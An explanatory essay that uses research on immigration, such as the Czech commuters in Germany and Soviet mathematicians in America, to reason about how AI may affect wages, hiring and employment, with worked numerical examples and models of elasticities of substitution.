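An invented example shows how average pay can hold steady while individual workers' pay falls. A town has 50 workers on €10 an hour and 50 on €20, so the average is €15. Everyone's pay then falls by 2 per cent, to €9.80 and €19.60. Meanwhile, six of the low-paid workers leave for ordinary reasons and employers do not replace them. The average for the remaining 94 is €15.01. A researcher comparing the two averages would find no loss of pay, although every remaining worker earns less.

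Economists have often had only this kind of data, with a new sample of people in each survey. On the German border, adjusting for age, sex and schooling recovered only part of the wage loss missing from such data, because the natives whom employers stopped hiring were also lower paid than others with the same schooling.

After the commuters came, a larger share of employed natives held jobs that mainly involved abstract tasks, because fewer natives entered routine jobs. Some earlier research interpreted such a rise as natives moving into better work to escape competition, but individual records from the border region show almost no such moves.

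Economists could easily repeat both errors with AI. If employers stop recruiting junior staff in an occupation exposed to AI, average pay there will rise, and so will the share of staff who do senior work. Neither change would mean that AI had made any particular worker better off.

### What data on AI would need to contain

Dustmann and colleagues point out that studies of import competition and of automation have the same problem as studies of immigration. Their arithmetic would also apply to AI, with an exposed occupation in place of a border municipality, though this is an inference. A fall in the occupation's employment would then combine people who lost work, people who never entered it, and people who moved to other occupations.

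To separate these, economists need records that start before late 2022 and follow the same people across employers and through periods without work. A payroll company's records show when someone leaves a client firm, but not whether that person retired, was dismissed or joined a firm that uses a different payroll company. They also omit people who have not yet had a first job. To include these people, economists would have to link the payroll records to college records and compare how soon graduates in different subjects found work before and after AI spread. They could also copy the German test and follow unemployed people whose last job was in an exposed occupation.

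The age pattern in Germany shows the risk of looking for harm in only one group. AI researchers have paid most attention to young workers, which makes sense if AI mainly affects hiring. But if Dustmann and colleagues had looked only at young incumbents, they would have missed the job losses among older workers, the only group that lost jobs it already held.

Layoffs would be a late sign of trouble in any occupation with a normal rate of turnover. If 17 per cent of a firm's staff left voluntarily each year and the firm stopped hiring, its staff would shrink by 43 per cent in three years without any layoffs.

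A fall in hiring does not by itself show that AI is the cause. Dustmann and colleagues note that labour markets adjust to recessions much as the border region adjusted to the commuters, with pay in existing jobs hardly changing and firms hiring less. Economists could separate the commuters' effect from a recession's by using each municipality's distance to the nearest border crossing. Individual records can show who bears a loss in an AI-exposed occupation, but to show that AI caused it, economists also need a comparable way to separate its effect from a recession's.

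### The customers who went home

Dustmann and colleagues offer three reasons why the Czech commuters may have hurt native workers more than other immigrants have. The commuters spent their wages at home, so local businesses gained few customers. The study covers only the first few years after a large and unexpected shock. Firms may also have put off investing because they thought the supply of commuters was temporary. All three reasons apply to every municipality that received commuters, and the study does not separate their effects.

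Dustmann and Schönberg write that the existing literature "has largely ignored" the effect immigrants have as customers. But *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017), the National Academies' long survey of American research, includes growth in consumer demand among the things that determine how immigration affects jobs and pay.

Hong and McLaren (2015) explain the effect with a simple model in *Are Immigrants a Shot in the Arm for the Local Economy?* A town has two kinds of business. Some sell goods to the rest of the world, so their sales do not depend on the town's population. Others, such as barbers and cafés, sell only to residents. If residents spend a fraction θ of their income on local services, each newcomer creates θ service jobs at the going wage. Hong and McLaren put θ at about 0.83. So 1,000 immigrants add 1,000 workers to the town but also demand for 830,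 and wages need to fall only enough for employers to take on the other 170. If the 1,000 are commuters who spend nothing locally, θ is zero, and wages or native employment must adjust to all of them.

In the model, a larger population can also support more kinds of restaurant and shop, which benefits existing residents in a way that does not show up in wage figures. If this benefit is large enough, the town attracts workers from elsewhere and ends up with more than 1,000 new jobs. Using US census data from 1980 to 2000, Hong and McLaren estimated that each immigrant created 1.2 local jobs, most of which went to native workers. About 62 per cent of the jobs were in services that people have to buy locally.

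That is a large effect, and other research casts some doubt on it. William Olney found that low-skilled immigration to American cities brought in new small businesses, but mainly in industries that could have set up anywhere, rather than in local services. That is what we would expect if immigrants mattered more as workers than as customers. Hong and McLaren reply that Olney looked at changes in the immigrant share of a city's population, which holds the number of customers steady. They studied what happens when that number grows, and measured the effect over decades instead of single years.

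The consumption effect may also help explain why Card found so little harm in Miami. Bodvarsson, Lewer and Van den Berg (2007), in *Measuring Immigration's Effects on Labor Demand*, combined wages in nine retail labour markets with retail spending in Miami and four comparison cities. They concluded that the refugees lowered retail wages by competing for work and raised them by shopping, and the two effects cancelled out. The wage data consist of about 6,600 survey responses over seven years, or roughly 100 for each market in each year, so this evidence shares some of the small-sample weakness of the rest of the Mariel debate.

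Two of the three researchers had earlier studied nearly the opposite of the Czech scheme. In late 1990 a new meatpacking plant in Lexington, Nebraska, hired more than 2,500 Hispanic immigrants. The plant sold its meat elsewhere, so the newcomers competed for jobs in one industry and spent their pay in others. Retail wages and house prices in the county rose substantially relative to those in eight similar counties. But the plant would have brought money into the county no matter who worked there, so the increases can't all be attributed to immigration.

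The best data come from Norway, where the number of workers from eastern Europe rose quickly after the European Union expanded in 2004 and 2007. *The Labor Supply Curve is Upward Sloping* (Galaasen, Kostøl and colleagues, 2025) matched employment histories to records of debit card payments and bank transfers by everyone living in Norway. The matched records show which industries in each area sold most to immigrants and which employed them. Natives who had worked in industries that sold more to immigrants had higher earnings growth afterwards. By 2015, a worker at the 75th percentile of exposure to immigrants' spending earned about 6,000 kroner a year more than one at the 25th, a difference equal to 1.3 per cent of average pay in 2003. Before the expansion, the two groups' earnings had grown at the same rate. This is a relative effect, so it shows who gained most from immigrants' spending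 but not how many jobs the spending created.

Spending therefore seems to affect native workers, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Taking Hong and McLaren's θ literally, 100 Czechs who moved to a German town would have created 83 service jobs, nearly enough to make up for the native jobs lost to commuters. But their estimate is for American cities. Residents of a village of a few thousand people do much of their shopping in the next town, and the Czechs earned low wages. Some economists have also found large losses of native employment where the immigrants did live locally, including Albrecht Glitz, who studied immigrants whom the German government had assigned to particular places. The missing customers probably explain part of the large job losses near the border, but we cannot tell from the available studies how much.

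### Where 100 of saved wages go

The commuters' wages created work in Czech towns, which the German records did not cover. Wages that an employer saves by using AI also create work somewhere, since the money always goes to somebody.

Suppose a firm used to pay 100 a month to clerks who process invoices, and now uses AI for the work. The clerks spent 90 of the 100 and have not yet found other jobs. The firm might pass 50 on to its customers in lower prices, keep 30 as extra profit and pay 20 to the AI supplier. How much of this is spent straight away depends on who receives it. Customers, who are mostly workers, spend 90 per cent of what they save from the lower prices. Owners spend 20 per cent of their extra profit. The supplier uses half of its revenue to buy chips, electricity and buildings, pays a quarter to its staff and keeps a quarter for its owners. Its staff also spend 90 per cent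 of what they receive and its owners 20 per cent, so 77.5 of every 100 the supplier receives is spent.

All of these numbers are invented, but changing the split shows what matters.

| Situation | To customers | To owners | To AI supplier | Spent at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerks keep their jobs | – | – | – | 90 |
| The firm shares the savings | 50 | 30 | 20 | 66.5 |
| Competitors force prices down | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80.5 |
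| The firm has no competitors | 10 | 70 | 20 | 38.5 |
| The supplier charges nearly as much as the clerks did | 10 | 10 | 80 | 73 |

Spending falls in every case, by about a tenth when competition is strong and by more than half when the firm can keep the savings. Competition among the firms that use AI therefore matters as much as how many tasks AI can do. The 73 in the supplier's row is higher than one might expect because a company that is building data centres spends most of what it earns. If it stopped building and paid the money to its owners, that figure would fall to 41, assuming its staff costs stayed the same.

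Saved money can also pay for work. Owners who do not spend their profits put them in a bank or buy shares. If another business borrows the money to build a factory, the builders get paid. Workers lose out on the saved money only if nobody wants to borrow it.

The number of jobs that spending creates also depends on what the money buys. If 60 of every 100 spent in shops and cafés goes to wages, the customers' 45 in the first example pays for 27 in wages. If shops and cafés use AI too and only 20 of every 100 goes to wages, the same 45 pays for 9. Spending therefore creates many jobs while people still make plenty of the things customers want, and fewer as AI spreads to those things. Hong and McLaren's service jobs are among the harder ones to automate, since work like cutting hair has to be done in person. Lower prices can also create jobs in the firm itself, if cheaper invoices bring in so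 many customers that it needs more people for the work AI cannot do.

The new jobs may also be far from the clerks' town. An economist who compared that town with others would find a loss, as on the German border, but would have trouble seeing gains spread thinly across the others. Even if the gains matched the loss, a clerk in a town without hiring would be no better off.

### An island where workers cannot buy the fish

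The economist Alex Imas considers the extreme case in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* The essay starts from a parable, suggested by another economist, Tom Cunningham, about an island with 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. The workers use the owners' nets and ladders and spend all their wages. The owners are rich, but each can eat only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day.

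Somebody invents nets that fish by themselves. The workers move to the coconut groves, fish gets cheaper, and everybody may be better off. Then somebody invents a machine that picks coconuts, and the workers have no other work to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners want only 200 between them, so the machines stand idle and the economy shrinks.

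Imas turns this into a model in which firms produce only what people will buy. People spend a basic amount whatever they earn, plus a fraction of their income, which is 0.9 for workers and 0.2 for owners. Output is then

output = basic spending / (1 − average fraction spent)

If workers receive 60 per cent of all income, the average fraction is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With basic spending of 38, output is 38 / 0.38, or 100. If AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, the average fraction drops to 0.235. Lower prices raise basic spending, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output is then 40 / 0.765, or about 52, a fall of nearly 48 per cent, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

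The workers' share doesn't need to fall that far to cause a slump in the model. With basic spending at 40, output falls below 100 once the share drops under about 57 per cent. But if cheaper goods raised basic spending to 76, the share could fall to about 6 per cent before output shrank. So the result depends mostly on whether people run out of things to want, and the answer built into the model is an assumption.

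The simple version also assumes that nobody invests what the owners save. Imas relaxes this assumption in a second version, in which firms invest 15 per cent of output before AI. To keep output at 100 after the workers' share collapses, firms would have to invest more than half of it, which is hard to imagine when they expect few customers. Falling interest rates would normally encourage investment, but rates cannot fall far below zero, and output falls to about 37.

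Despite these figures, Imas answers the essay's title with "Probably not." Even people who expect rapid progress in AI mostly expect a gradual transition, with humans keeping work that requires physical presence or trust, or that the law reserves for them. Owners with money to spare may find new things to buy, as earlier generations did with air conditioning and foreign travel. A government facing such a slump would probably respond with more social insurance or shorter working weeks. Imas expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth, not reverse it, but adds that workers could be much worse off even while the economy grows.

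One reader of the essay also objected that people have to make the coconut harvesters, so some wages survive until machines make those too. The same reader questioned Imas's main example of a satisfied want, artificial light. Its price fell by a factor of about 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and Imas argues that people did not use 40,000 times more of it. The reader estimated that they use about 13,000 times more per person, which does not suggest that their demand was satisfied quickly.

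These are good reasons to doubt the complete collapse, but they are less reassuring about any particular group of workers. New wants take time to create jobs, and those jobs may need skills that the displaced workers lack. The slump on the German border was local and most people elsewhere never noticed it, yet natives without work in 1990 were still less likely to have a job five years later.

Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which the trouble comes from too little saving rather than too little spending. Programmers write code that lasts, so old code eventually competes with them and lowers their wages. Young people save out of their wages, so lower wages leave less money for machines and buildings. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below where it began, with wages down by a quarter. If young people save much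 more of their pay, the decline does not happen. The two models make opposite assumptions about what owners do with their money, so an economy is unlikely to suffer from both problems at once.

Imas's preferred remedy, which would help in either case, is a public fund that owns a large share of the country's capital and pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's fund does with oil money. People without wages would then have money to spend and a stake in the economy's savings. Imas would not let people sell their stakes, because anyone who did could end up with neither wages nor dividends.

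## The dispute over how closely immigrants substitute for native workers

The workers on Imas's island lost everything because machines could do every job they did. Immigrants rarely replace natives so completely, since they differ in language, training and experience. For twenty years economists have argued over how much those differences protect natives. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it is infinite, employers can swap an immigrant for a native with the same schooling. The lower it is, the less an additional immigrant threatens the native's pay.

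### Thirty-two groups of workers

In his 2003 study, Borjas sorted American men into 32 groups, by four levels of schooling and eight five-year bands of work experience, and followed the groups from 1960 to about 2000. He reasoned that a young high school dropout competes far more with other young dropouts than with a graduate or a dropout with thirty years of experience. Natives who leave a city when immigrants arrive stay in the same group, because they cannot change their age and seldom go back to school.

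Immigration had enlarged some groups much more than others, and the pattern changed from decade to decade. Borjas compared the groups' wages after subtracting changes shared by everyone with the same schooling in the same year. He found that wages fell by 3 to 4 per cent for each 10 per cent that immigration added to a group. If immigrants add 20 per cent to the number of dropouts with ten years' experience and 5 per cent to the number with thirty, the less experienced dropouts' pay should fall by 4.5 to 6 per cent relative to that of the more experienced. Because the method removes changes shared by all dropouts, it does not show what immigration did to the wages of dropouts as a whole.

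Borjas needed a model of the whole economy to estimate an effect on everyone from these gaps. His model treated immigrants and natives in the same group as perfect substitutes.

### Ottaviano and Peri's elasticity of 20

Gianmarco Ottaviano and Giovanni Peri dropped that assumption in *Rethinking the Effect of Immigration on Wages* (2012). If immigrants and natives in a group were interchangeable, the ratio of their wages would not depend on how many immigrants there were. Ottaviano and Peri found that a 10 per cent rise in the number of immigrants per native in a group lowered immigrants' pay relative to natives' by about 0.5 per cent, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 20.

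That slightly imperfect substitution changed the conclusion, because new immigrants then competed most with earlier immigrants. Ottaviano and Peri calculated that immigration between 1990 and 2006 had left the wages of less educated natives unchanged or up to 1 per cent higher.

Borjas, Jeffrey Grogger and Gordon Hanson objected that Ottaviano and Peri's finding depended on counting students still in high school as dropouts. When they removed these students from the sample, the evidence of imperfect substitution disappeared. Borjas later made the same complaint about Peri's work on Miami.

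The two sides also disagreed about how to average wages. Ottaviano and Peri took the average wage in a group and then its logarithm, while Borjas and his co-authors took the logarithm of each wage and averaged those. Two workers on $10 and $30 an hour have an average wage of $20 by the first method and the equivalent of $17.30 by the second. If pay is, or becomes, more unequal among immigrants than among natives, the two methods give different results for how the two groups' wages compare.

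Caiumi and Peri (2025), in *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux*, repeated the exercise with data up to 2023 and tried to correct a weakness of the original. A boom in some line of work can attract immigrants and also raise natives' pay, so immigration and pay may rise together for reasons unrelated to substitution. Caiumi and Peri therefore used each country's past mix of skills and its later emigration to the United States to predict how many immigrants each group would gain. They predicted the number of natives in each group by following the same people as they aged, since most 30-year-old graduates in 2000 were 35-year-old graduates in 2005.

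Caiumi and Peri estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 16 to 20 for 2000 to 2023, close to Ottaviano and Peri's figure. The same method gives about 33 to 56 for 1980 to 2019 for men and women together, and two of the four estimates are not statistically distinguishable from perfect substitution. Caiumi and Peri think the newer figure is lower because recent immigrants are better educated and choose different careers from native graduates, going into engineering more than law or sales. Among college graduates, the elasticity is about 10.

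The estimate is less stable for dropouts. It is about 9 when the sample includes everyone who worked and about 37 when it includes only full-time workers, and the second figure is too imprecise to rule out perfect substitution. Part-time workers, some of whom may still be students, seem to affect the estimate for this group considerably, as Borjas and his co-authors had argued.

### A thousand estimates

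*The Elasticity of Substitution between Native and Immigrant Labor* (Kantova, Havranek and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,091 estimates from 41 studies. Their average implies an elasticity of about 13. Elasticities from individual studies range from 6 to more than 500, and the few estimates for farm workers average 1.9.

Imprecise estimates should fall on both sides of the true value. In this collection they tend towards low elasticities, which suggests that researchers were more likely to report a noisy result when it pointed to imperfect substitution. After correcting for this, Kantova and colleagues get an elasticity of about 22, though some of their methods give estimates as high as 39.

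They then estimated the elasticity that an ideal study would find, using yearly data, hourly wages and finely divided groups. It is about 17 if the study compares regions and about 8 if it compares national groups, as Borjas did. The margins of error are wide, running from roughly 5 to 25 for the national figure and from about 9 to almost perfect substitution for the regional one. They also assume that the ideal study is as highly cited as any in the collection. This lowers both figures, because highly cited studies report lower elasticities, but being cited often is a doubtful sign of accuracy. They find that the disputed choice of averaging method changes the elasticity by only 1 to 5 points, less than the choice between regions and national groups.

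### What the number does to wages

Suppose immigrants earn a fifth of all the pay in one skill group, and their number rises by 20 per cent. The group's workforce grows by about 4 per cent. Employers can replace its members with workers of different experience, and Caiumi and Peri use an elasticity of 6.25 for that. The group's average pay therefore falls by 4 / 6.25, or 0.64 per cent. The elasticity between immigrants and natives, σ, decides how the two share the loss:

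native wage change = 4% × (1/σ − 1/6.25)

| Elasticity between immigrants and natives | Natives' pay | Immigrants' pay | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (national groups, ideal study) | −0.14% | −2.64% | −0.64% |
| 13 (uncorrected average) | −0.33% | −1.87% | −0.64% |
| 17 (regions, ideal study) | −0.40% | −1.58% | −0.64% |
| 22 (corrected average) | −0.46% | −1.37% | −0.64% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | −0.64% | −0.64% | −0.64% |

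The example leaves out interactions with other groups. Natives' loss more than quadruples from the top row to the bottom, and they would gain if the elasticity were below 6.25.

Kantova and colleagues write that raising the elasticity from 13 to 22 reduces immigration's pressure on immigrants' wages relative to natives' by about 40 per cent. But natives do worse under the higher figure, because they take a larger share of the loss.

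Nationally, immigrants' schooling mattered more for natives' pay than the elasticity of substitution between immigrants and natives. Caiumi and Peri calculate that immigration between 2000 and 2023 raised pay by 2.6 to 3.4 per cent for natives with a high school diploma or less and by 0.6 to 0.7 per cent for natives on average, though the average gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Over that period, immigrants added about 10 per cent to the hours worked by people who had been to college and about 3 per cent to the hours of everyone else. Caiumi and Peri use a response of 0.54 per cent in relative pay for each percentage point of that difference, which gives less educated workers a relative gain of nearly 4 per cent before accounting for differences between immigrants and natives. The gain for dropouts stayed at 2.8 per cent when they changed the immigrant-native elasticity. They also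 assume that investment has fully adjusted, which rules out losses from fixed capital.

Caiumi and Peri also find that a 10 per cent rise in the number of immigrants in a group went with a rise of about 0.4 to 0.65 percentage points in the share of its natives who had jobs. On the Czech border, by contrast, natives lost nearly as many jobs as commuters gained. Caiumi and Peri reply that a national comparison includes natives who find work elsewhere. But their records do not follow individuals, so gains for some natives may hide losses for others.

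### Graduates who wash dishes

In a 2016 article, *The Impact of Immigration: Why Do Studies Reach Such Different Results?*, Christian Dustmann, Uta Schönberg and Jan Stuhler, who also studied the Czech commuters, argue that results differ partly because some studies measure relative effects while others come closer to total effects. They add that some workers leave their jobs more readily than others when pay falls, so the group that receives the most immigrants need not lose the most work. German workers over 50 lost the most jobs to the commuters, although the commuters were mostly younger.

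They also object to how workers are grouped. A newly arrived engineer who speaks little English may wash dishes for several years, which economists call downgrading. A researcher who sorts people by schooling will count the engineer as competing with native engineers, when dishwashers are the ones who face more competition.

Grouping immigrants by education can mislead when many of them work in jobs below their qualifications, as an invented example shows. A country has 1,000 native graduates and 1,000 natives without degrees. A hundred immigrants arrive, 60 of them graduates, but 50 of the graduates take jobs that need no degree. The census shows a 6 per cent increase in graduates and a 4 per cent increase in everyone else. Counted by the jobs people do, the increases are 1 per cent and 9 per cent. If each 1 per cent increase in workers lowers wages by 0.4 per cent, graduates' wages fall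 by 0.4 per cent and other workers' wages fall by 3.6 per cent. A researcher using the census figures sees that wages fell by 3.2 points less in the group with the larger inflow, and wrongly concludes that immigration raises wages.

Downgrading can also make immigrants look like poorer substitutes for natives than they are. An immigrant engineer who washes dishes earns the going rate for dishwashers, so when more such engineers arrive, the pay of immigrant graduates falls relative to that of native graduates. A researcher would read this as imperfect substitution among graduates, even if immigrant and native dishwashers were interchangeable. Some low estimates of the elasticity of substitution may therefore come from placing immigrants in the wrong skill group. Grouping people by occupation or pay avoids part of this problem but creates another, because immigrants and natives both choose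 their occupations partly in response to immigration.

### Where AI belongs in the groups

Researchers who study AI have a similar sorting problem, though no source makes the comparison. AI systems have no schooling, so researchers assign them to occupations by scoring tasks. An inaccurate score puts AI in the wrong occupation, just as sorting by diploma can put an engineer in the wrong group.

*Labor, Despite AI* (Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2026) links American firms' survey answers about AI to their workers' tax records. One of its scores for an occupation's exposure to AI depends on how closely the occupation's tasks resemble the wording of AI specialists' résumés. Health record technicians rank first, mathematicians second and farmers third. Insurance underwriters, who judge risks from documents, score zero, as do dancers and janitors. If language models are helping underwriters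 more than farmers, a comparison based on this score would count many affected workers as unaffected and make AI's effect look too small, or even reverse its apparent direction.

Immigrants who first take jobs below their qualifications often move up as they learn the language and get those qualifications recognised, so a fixed classification becomes more accurate over time. A fixed score for AI is likely to become less accurate, because developers keep extending what the systems can do. The payroll studies of young workers, which sort people by age and AI exposure much as Borjas sorted them by schooling and experience, have this problem too.

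### When cheaper machines cost jobs

Even a perfect score would leave open whether AI helps or replaces the people in an occupation. Economists have had a rule for this since the 1930s. Suppose wages stay the same and machines become cheaper. The number of workers that employers want then changes with the price of machines at the rate

s(σ − η)

where s is the share of costs that goes to machines, σ is now the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers, and η is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers buy more when the product's price falls by 1 per cent. If σ is larger than η, cheaper machines reduce the demand for workers, so the two are substitutes. If η is larger, they are complements.

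Suppose machines make up a fifth of costs and their price falls by 30 per cent, so the product becomes about 6 per cent cheaper to make. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour, is 2, employers use 12 per cent less labour for each unit they produce. If η, the price elasticity of demand for the product, is 1, customers buy 6 per cent more units, and employment falls by about 6 per cent. If σ is only 0.5, employers use just 3 per cent less labour per unit, and with the same rise in sales, employment rises by about 3 per cent.

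| σ | η | Labour saved per unit | Extra sales | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12% | 6% | −6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3% | 6% | +3% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% | 0% | −3% |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 5.4% | 8% | +2.6% |
| 3 | 1.34 | 18% | 8% | −10% |

The rule is approximate for a price cut this large. The exact figures for the first two rows are a fall of 7.9 per cent and a rise of 3.4 per cent. In the third row customers buy the same amount whatever the price, as happens in mathematics when universities have a set number of posts. In that case jobs are lost even when σ is low.

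The same logic applies to the table of immigrants' and natives' wages. There, the elasticity of 6.25 served as η, because it measures how readily employers buy more of a group's work when that work gets cheaper. Natives lose as long as σ is higher than 6.25. Ottaviano and Peri, and Caiumi and Peri, describe an elasticity of 20 as complementarity, but they mean only that immigrants and natives are imperfect substitutes. Under the rule, the two are still substitutes within a single skill group, and natives' gains come from immigrants in other groups.

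Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, build the rule into a model of the whole economy, in which wages can move and workers can change occupation. They note that an earlier model of immigration by Ariel Burstein and colleagues leads to a similar expression, with immigrants in the place of machines. In the simplest version of their model, when new technology makes one occupation's work cheaper than another's, the workers' relative wage changes by

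(σ − η) / (σ + κ − 1)

for each 1 per cent change in relative cost. The new term, κ, measures how readily workers switch occupation. With σ at 3 and η at 1.34, a relative cost that falls by 10 per cent lowers the occupation's relative wage by about 2.5 per cent if its workers move as readily as young Americans do (κ of 4.7), and by about 3.4 per cent if they move as little as older ones (κ of 2.9). Carpena and Galle estimated these mobility figures from American data, the young workers' rather imprecisely.

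They knew of no direct estimates of σ for AI, so they borrowed a range of 0.9 to 3 from studies of earlier technology, such as robots and office computers. They placed each occupation within that range according to how people used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for its tasks, with a higher σ where users mostly handed tasks over than where they mostly worked alongside it. They took the size of the AI shock from an experiment in which consultants with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, finished tasks about 25 per cent faster.

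With these inputs, every occupation gains, administrative workers and scientific technicians gain least, and AI slightly narrows the pay gap between people with more and less education. When the model also allows for unemployment and changes in hours, total real income rises by 8.7 per cent. The reliability of these results depends on the borrowed σ. The bottom two rows of the table above use the two ends of Carpena and Galle's range, and the same price cut raises employment by 2.6 per cent at one end and lowers it by 10 per cent at the other. They chose the range partly to match evidence that hiring had fallen in the most automated occupations, so the model does not independently confirm that evidence.

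### Wages at firms that adopted AI

Chequer and colleagues estimated AI's effects on workers at firms that adopted it in 2021 and 2022. They compared workers in the tenth of occupations most exposed to AI with other workers at the same firm in the same year. After adoption, the exposed workers' pay grew by 2 to 3 per cent more than their colleagues', and they were no more likely to be laid off. Among firms that used AI, 83 per cent said it had not changed the size of their workforce, while 10 per cent had expanded and 6 per cent had cut jobs.

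The average does not show the losses at firms that shrank, where exposed workers' wage growth was about 6 to 7 percentage points lower than that of less exposed colleagues. Because this estimate compares colleagues, it measures a relative effect and leaves out anyone the firm never hired.

Chequer and colleagues then fitted a model in which AI learns from data that workers generate and takes over the part of their skill that it can learn. The wage gains in the year of adoption imply an elasticity of about 1.9 between what AI contributes and the skills it cannot replace, which they describe as strong complementarity. By the rule above, 1.9 would make AI a substitute for workers wherever η is lower than that, as Carpena and Galle assume. The two studies reach different conclusions from similar numbers because firms in Chequer and colleagues' model can sell everything they make without lowering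 the price.

The model's forecasts depend heavily on the elasticity staying constant. A ninefold rise in exposure raises unemployment from 4.5 to 6.3 per cent in the long run. If AI also becomes a perfect substitute for the skills it cannot replace today, unemployment reaches 14.8 per cent, even though average wages nearly double.

The wage evidence comes from tax records that stop in 2023 and a survey that may miss modern chatbots, so it covers early users of older AI, many of whom did their own AI research. The exposed workers may also have gained because their employers were growing in the areas where the firms used AI. The economic model's assumption that AI needs workers' data looks weaker than it did, since developers now train AI partly by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

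### AI that lets more people in

AI can also change who is able to compete for a job. A nurse with a good diagnostic assistant can do some work that used to require a doctor, and a paralegal can use AI to draft documents that used to require a lawyer. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) treats this as an increase in labour supply, much like an inflow of immigrants into the doctors' and lawyers' skill groups.

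The researchers had language models rate how much expertise people need for each of 19,265 tasks in 923 American occupations, then rate the tasks again assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. They removed tasks that AI can do alone from each job. This gave each occupation a new, usually lower, entry requirement. They then used the spread of expertise across the workforce to calculate how many more people would meet it.

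Suppose 100 people are qualified for an occupation, and AI makes each of them 20 per cent more productive and lets 20 more people enter. If the elasticity of demand is 2, higher productivity raises the wage by about 10 per cent and the new entrants lower it by about 10 per cent, so the wage stays about the same. If the elasticity is 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price, so higher productivity doesn't change the wage and the entrants lower it by about 20 per cent. The exposure score would be the same in both cases. Hosseini and Lichtinger find that occupations with nearly the same exposure often differ widely in how many newcomers AI would let in.

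In their calculations, productivity gains widen the pay gaps between occupations by more than lower barriers narrow them. The very best paid gain most, because few people are close enough to their level of expertise for AI to make up the difference. Jobs in the upper middle lose some of their scarcity value. Low-paid jobs gain a little as workers leave them for better ones, which would not happen if the newcomers to those better jobs came from abroad. In a second model, where switching jobs takes time, lower barriers on their own reduce inequality between occupations by about 9 per cent, and four fifths of that reduction takes nine years.

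The weak point is that AI models supplied the ratings. The ratings of existing jobs agree with measures of education, experience and pay, and the predicted split between automated and assisted tasks agrees with how people use Claude. Nobody can yet check the ratings of how much easier a task becomes with AI. The best outside support comes from job advertisements in 39 countries. After ChatGPT's release, advertised pay rose where automation left people the harder tasks, but not where it left them the easier ones.

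Immigration research transfers best to cases where AI enables people to do an occupation they weren't trained for, because these newcomers, like immigrants, work limited hours and spend their wages. The nearest equivalent to the immigrant-native elasticity would be the elasticity of substitution between them and workers trained for the occupation.

### Why AI needs its own elasticity

The immigrant-native elasticity cannot simply be reused for AI. If σ were 20 in the earlier example, with machines at a fifth of costs and η at 1, a 30 per cent cut in the price of machines would lead employers to lay off more than 99 per cent of the workers. Nothing like that has happened in occupations where AI has become much cheaper, so 20 cannot be the right number for AI in general. Immigrants and natives with the same schooling do broadly the same things, whereas an AI system can be far better than a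 person at one part of a job and useless at the next.

The immigrant-native figure also reflects how natives adapt. Caiumi and Peri found that when the number of immigrants per native in a group rose by 10 per cent, natives shifted by about 1.2 to 2.1 per cent towards jobs that rely more on speaking and writing than on manual work. Language models can do work in those jobs too, so workers may not be able to adapt to AI in the same way.

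Even an elasticity measured for AI would go out of date. The immigrant-native estimate fell from above 30 to under 20 when Caiumi and Peri concentrated on the years after 2000, and only the mix of people arriving had changed. With AI, the technology itself changes. A model that can do seven of a clerk's ten tasks may make the other three more valuable. Its successor may do nine or all ten, and the occupation can then move from the low end of Carpena and Galle's range to the high end, even if the same people work in it.

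AI's share of costs will also change. With σ at 3 and η at 1.34, a 30 per cent cut in the price of AI eliminates about 10 per cent of jobs when AI is a fifth of costs, and about 25 per cent when it is half. Economists would have to re-estimate σ, η and the cost share for each occupation as new models come into use, and they would need records of what employers pay for AI and how much work it does. Caiumi and Peri could combine 23 years of census data and treat the elasticity as a constant, while the best American estimate for AI comes from firms that adopted it before or around the time ChatGPT appeared.

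## Soviet mathematicians and online freelancers

In the rule s(σ − η), η measures how much more customers buy when a price falls. Economists rarely have a good estimate of η for a single profession, but they have studied two professions that differed greatly in how much they could grow. Soviet mathematicians came to American universities in the early 1990s, when there were few new posts for anyone. German Jewish chemists had arrived about sixty years earlier, in a field where anyone with a useful new compound could patent it.

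### Americans who worked in Soviet fields

For most of the twentieth century the Soviet authorities restricted mathematicians' contact with foreign colleagues, and Soviet and American mathematicians specialised in different fields. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but 0.06 on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of them emigrated, 336 to the United States. Those 336 made up only 1.5 per cent of the American profession, but between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, against 7 for Americans.

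Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, scored 29,392 Americans by how closely the spread of their earlier papers across 63 fields matched the Soviet one. One score is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 means no relation. They then checked whether publication fell after 1992 among people with higher scores, relative to those with lower scores. An AI exposure score similarly compares people's usual work with what AI does well. This parallel is an inference, and Borjas and Doran had the advantage of counting the newcomers' papers in each field.

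Going from a correlation of 0 to 1 with the Soviets' research lowered an American mathematician's output by 0.13 papers a year, or 2.2 over 17 years. That is about a third of the 6.8 papers the average American published in that time. The loss is the gap between someone who worked in exactly the same fields as the Soviets and someone whose work was unrelated to theirs, though Borjas and Doran call it the average American's loss. Among the ten most prolific Americans, Avner Friedman was the closest to the Soviets, with a correlation of 0.63.

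Borjas and Doran's forecast gives a better idea of the size of the effect. They used output up to 1991 to predict how many papers Americans would publish each year from 1992 to 1999.

| Americans, by overlap with Soviet fields | Papers forecast | Papers published | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 | −21% |
| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 | +2% |
| Least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 | +39% |
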